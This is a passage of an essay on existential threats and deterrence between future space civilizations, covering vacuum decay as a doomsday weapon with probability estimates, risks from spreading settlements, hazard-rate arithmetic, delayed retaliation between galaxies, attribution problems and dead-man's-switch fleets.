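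Wiblin points out that a civilization that wants another to stop doing something could probably get its way with fewer resources by negotiation or trade than by war. For Bob, that may mean paying Alice. If so, strong defences could produce a universe with very little war but a lot of successful extortion. Such defences help more against threats of conquest or destruction, provided no weapon can get past them.

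### A weapon with no defence

One such weapon might be *vacuum decay*, in which empty space drops to a state of lower energy. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass, to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. If there is a deeper valley beyond the next hill, our universe is in a *false vacuum*, which is stable against small pushes but could one day drop to the lower state.

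Vacuum decay would begin with a tiny bubble of the new vacuum. Making the bubble's surface takes energy *σ* per unit of area, while filling its interior releases energy *ε* per unit of volume. A bubble with a radius below 2*σ*/*ε* shrinks away, and a larger one keeps growing. The growing bubble's wall would soon move at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with almost no warning. *Vacuum Decay* likens it to a bomb, because it would release far more energy than was needed to trigger it.

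The 2026 essay *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilization could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at about 25%, combining two routes.

The first goes through the Higgs field. The essay gives a 70% chance that the field has a lower valley, because the best current theory of particles predicts one but may fail at very high energies. Starting a bubble would take less than a kilojoule (about a quarter of a food calorie), but it would require arranging a huge number of Higgs particles in one precise, inward-moving wave. The essay gives a 10% chance that anyone could ever do this. It also gives a 20% chance that tiny black holes would start the decay and, if so, a 30% chance that someone could make them, which together give 6%. If the lower valley exists, the chance that at least one method would work is therefore about 15%. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it exists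 gives roughly 10%.

The second route depends on a theory of gravity at the smallest scales, which nobody has yet. The essay gives an 80% chance that our vacuum is unstable under such a theory and a 20% chance that someone could exploit that instability, so this route has a 16% chance of working. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.90 × 0.84, or about 24%.

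These are one physicist's guesses, multiplied together, and other specialists disagree widely. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) wrote to 105 researchers and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is unstable. They were also asked how likely it is that any technology could reliably trigger the vacuum's decay if it is unstable. Eleven of the 20 answered 0%, and five answered 90% or more. The paper reports an average of 18.8%, but those five answers alone would make the average at least 22.5%.

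The respondents who answered 0% often argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, the hot early universe or some later natural event would already have done so. Those at the high end argued that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. *Destroying the universe* weakens the first argument. Cosmic rays have collided harmlessly at enormous energies, but only two at a time, and nature has probably never produced anything like the arrangement of many particles that the Higgs route requires.

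The equipment required also determines how many parties could make the threat. With existing methods, an accelerator powerful enough to make tiny black holes would be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* describes a possible design the size of the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the Sun. Neighbours might notice either machine during construction.

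A threat to trigger vacuum decay is more like a nuclear threat than like Alice's, because anyone who carried it out would die. Most parties would therefore struggle to make such a threat believable. The exception is a party that thinks the universe contains so much suffering that it would be better if nothing existed. By its own standards, that party would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, and no retaliation could deter it.

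### Why more settlements may mean more danger

Jordan Stone, who also led the survey, argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that disasters of this kind are almost inevitable once civilization spreads across a galaxy. Settlements around different stars would be far apart and govern themselves. Each might have only a tiny chance of starting something that destroys them all, but there would be a huge number of settlements over a very long time, and it would need to happen only once. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale.

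Settling more places does protect against local disasters. In an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, each settlement has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone. With *n* settlements, the chance of losing everything in a century is roughly 0.1^*n* + *n*/1,000,000 for small *n*. This chance falls from 10% with one settlement to 7 in a million with six, then starts to rise. With a million settlements, it is 63%.

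One reader replied to Stone that people will almost certainly build a superintelligence before they settle other stars, and that it would then control every colony and prevent such acts. Stone answered that the first settlers might leave before a superintelligence existed, and might refuse to be governed by an AI when later expeditions caught up with them. Stone also concedes that the argument fails if the colonies think alike. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone suggests sending the same AI system to every star, or limiting the resources any one group may own and giving an enforcer the power to uphold the limit.

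Vacuum decay would not necessarily destroy everything. *Destroying the universe* models settlers who spread outward while bubbles of vacuum decay start behind them. If the settlers travel at very nearly the speed of light, those at the frontier stay ahead until the expansion of the universe puts them permanently out of reach. If they travel more slowly, the bubbles catch nearly all of them.

### A thousand parties for a million years

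Suppose *K* parties act independently and each has the same constant hazard rate, *h*. The chance that none of them carries out a threat in *T* years is e^(−*KhT*). The table gives the result for a thousand parties over a million years.

| Yearly hazard per party | Expected executions | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 10^434 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

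Even the last row may overstate the chance that no threat is carried out, because threats are usually made between pairs of parties. A thousand parties form 499,500 pairs. If the two parties in every pair threaten each other and the hazard is one in a trillion per pair, that chance drops from 99.9% to 61%.

The nuclear record is far too weak to support yearly hazards as low as one in a trillion. It is consistent with a yearly rate of up to 3.7%, which is 37 billion times higher. By the rule of three, a thousand parties would have to go three billion years without any of them carrying out a threat before their record alone could establish the lower figure. Confidence in such a low rate would have to come from understanding how the threats and their safeguards work.

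How much a given hazard matters depends on what an execution does. A threat of vacuum decay can be executed only once. Alice's kind of threat can be executed many times, and the harm depends on how much of the universe's resources the executions use. If each party has a one in a million chance per year of executing a threat, and doing so uses all of its resources for a year, executions use only about a millionth of all resources. If each execution lasts a thousand years, the share is about 0.1%. For someone who gives bad things 100 times the weight of good ones, that lowers the value of the future to about 90% of its maximum. A thousand executions in a million years would therefore be a serious but survivable loss.

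The formula also assumes that the parties fail independently. Suppose all thousand use the same AI system, which has a 90% chance of being perfectly safe and a 10% chance of having a flaw that gives each party a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out its threat. The chance of a million years without an execution is then about 90%. If each party used a different system with the same odds, about a hundred systems would be flawed and an execution would be practically certain. With so many parties, sharing a system is therefore much safer than using different ones, even though it makes every party depend on the same design.

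Over unlimited time, the combined hazard of all the parties would have to keep falling fast enough, even as their number grew.

### Retaliation after five million years

If Andromeda attacked the Milky Way with lasers, it could not suffer retaliation for at least five million years. An impatient attacker might ignore retaliation that distant. Suppose it would gain 10 immediately and lose 1,000 to retaliation, and that it gives each year one millionth less weight than the year before. After five million years the loss counts for 1,000 × e^(−5), or about 6.7, so the attack looks worthwhile. Between opposite sides of a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, the delay is 200,000 years and the loss still counts for about 819, far more than the gain.

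An attacker that wanted to settle the other galaxy would also have to wait to do so, which makes attacking much less tempting. A perfectly patient attacker would be deterred at any distance, provided it believed its victim's descendants would still want revenge.

Delay also makes mistakes less likely. A civilization whose weapons are scattered and hidden could investigate an alarm for a thousand years and lose almost nothing by waiting, whereas nuclear officers have had only a few minutes.

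The essay *Colder Wars* argues that mutually assured destruction would fail in space because a civilization might not find out who had attacked it. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb to its maker from the fallout, but someone could attack a planet with an asteroid from its own solar system and leave no such evidence. An attacker could also steal an asteroid from a second civilization and throw it at a third, which might then retaliate against the second.

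Having more suspects makes the problem worse. Suppose the evidence is 100 times more likely if a particular suspect is guilty than if anyone else is. If all suspects were equally likely before the evidence, the chance that this one is guilty is 99% when there are two suspects but only 9% when there are 999.

*Colder Wars* goes too far in concluding that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed, at least for civilizations that have dispersed. Its examples are mostly fixed targets such as planets, and a strike that leaves billions of habitats intact achieves little. A laser fired from another galaxy would also reveal the attacker's general direction. The paper's argument is much stronger within a single galaxy, where there may be many suspects nearby and Millidge's defences give the least protection.

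### Getting the hazard low enough

*Colder Wars* suggests that a civilization could hide a fleet in deep space with orders to attack if a regular signal from home stopped. This would make retaliation nearly certain, but an equipment failure could also trigger an attack. Suppose the signal comes once a year and the fleet misses one in a thousand at random. If the fleet attacked after a single missed signal, it would probably start a war by mistake within a thousand years. If it waited until it had missed four in a row, the chance of a mistaken attack in any year would be about 0.001^4, or one in a trillion.

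Copies can protect the fleet's instructions in a similar way. If each copy has a one in 100,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the fleet follows the majority and repairs damaged copies annually, the majority of three copies would be wrong about three times in ten billion years. With five copies, it would be wrong about once in a hundred trillion years. Advanced machines could therefore achieve lower failure rates than any human organisation could, at least for random faults.

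Other faults would affect every copy or every signal at once. If the fleet's only receiver had a one in a million chance each year of breaking without anyone noticing, the hazard would return to about one in a million, however many missed signals the fleet waited for. Several receivers of different designs would help, but an enemy could still jam them all, or a cloud of dust could drift between the fleet and its home.

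Error correction also preserves whatever its designers wrote. If they misjudged what should count as an attack, the machine would keep that mistake for millions of years. Error correction also wouldn't stop a party from deciding to carry out its threat, whether from hatred, for its reputation or because it has committed itself, since such a decision is not an error.
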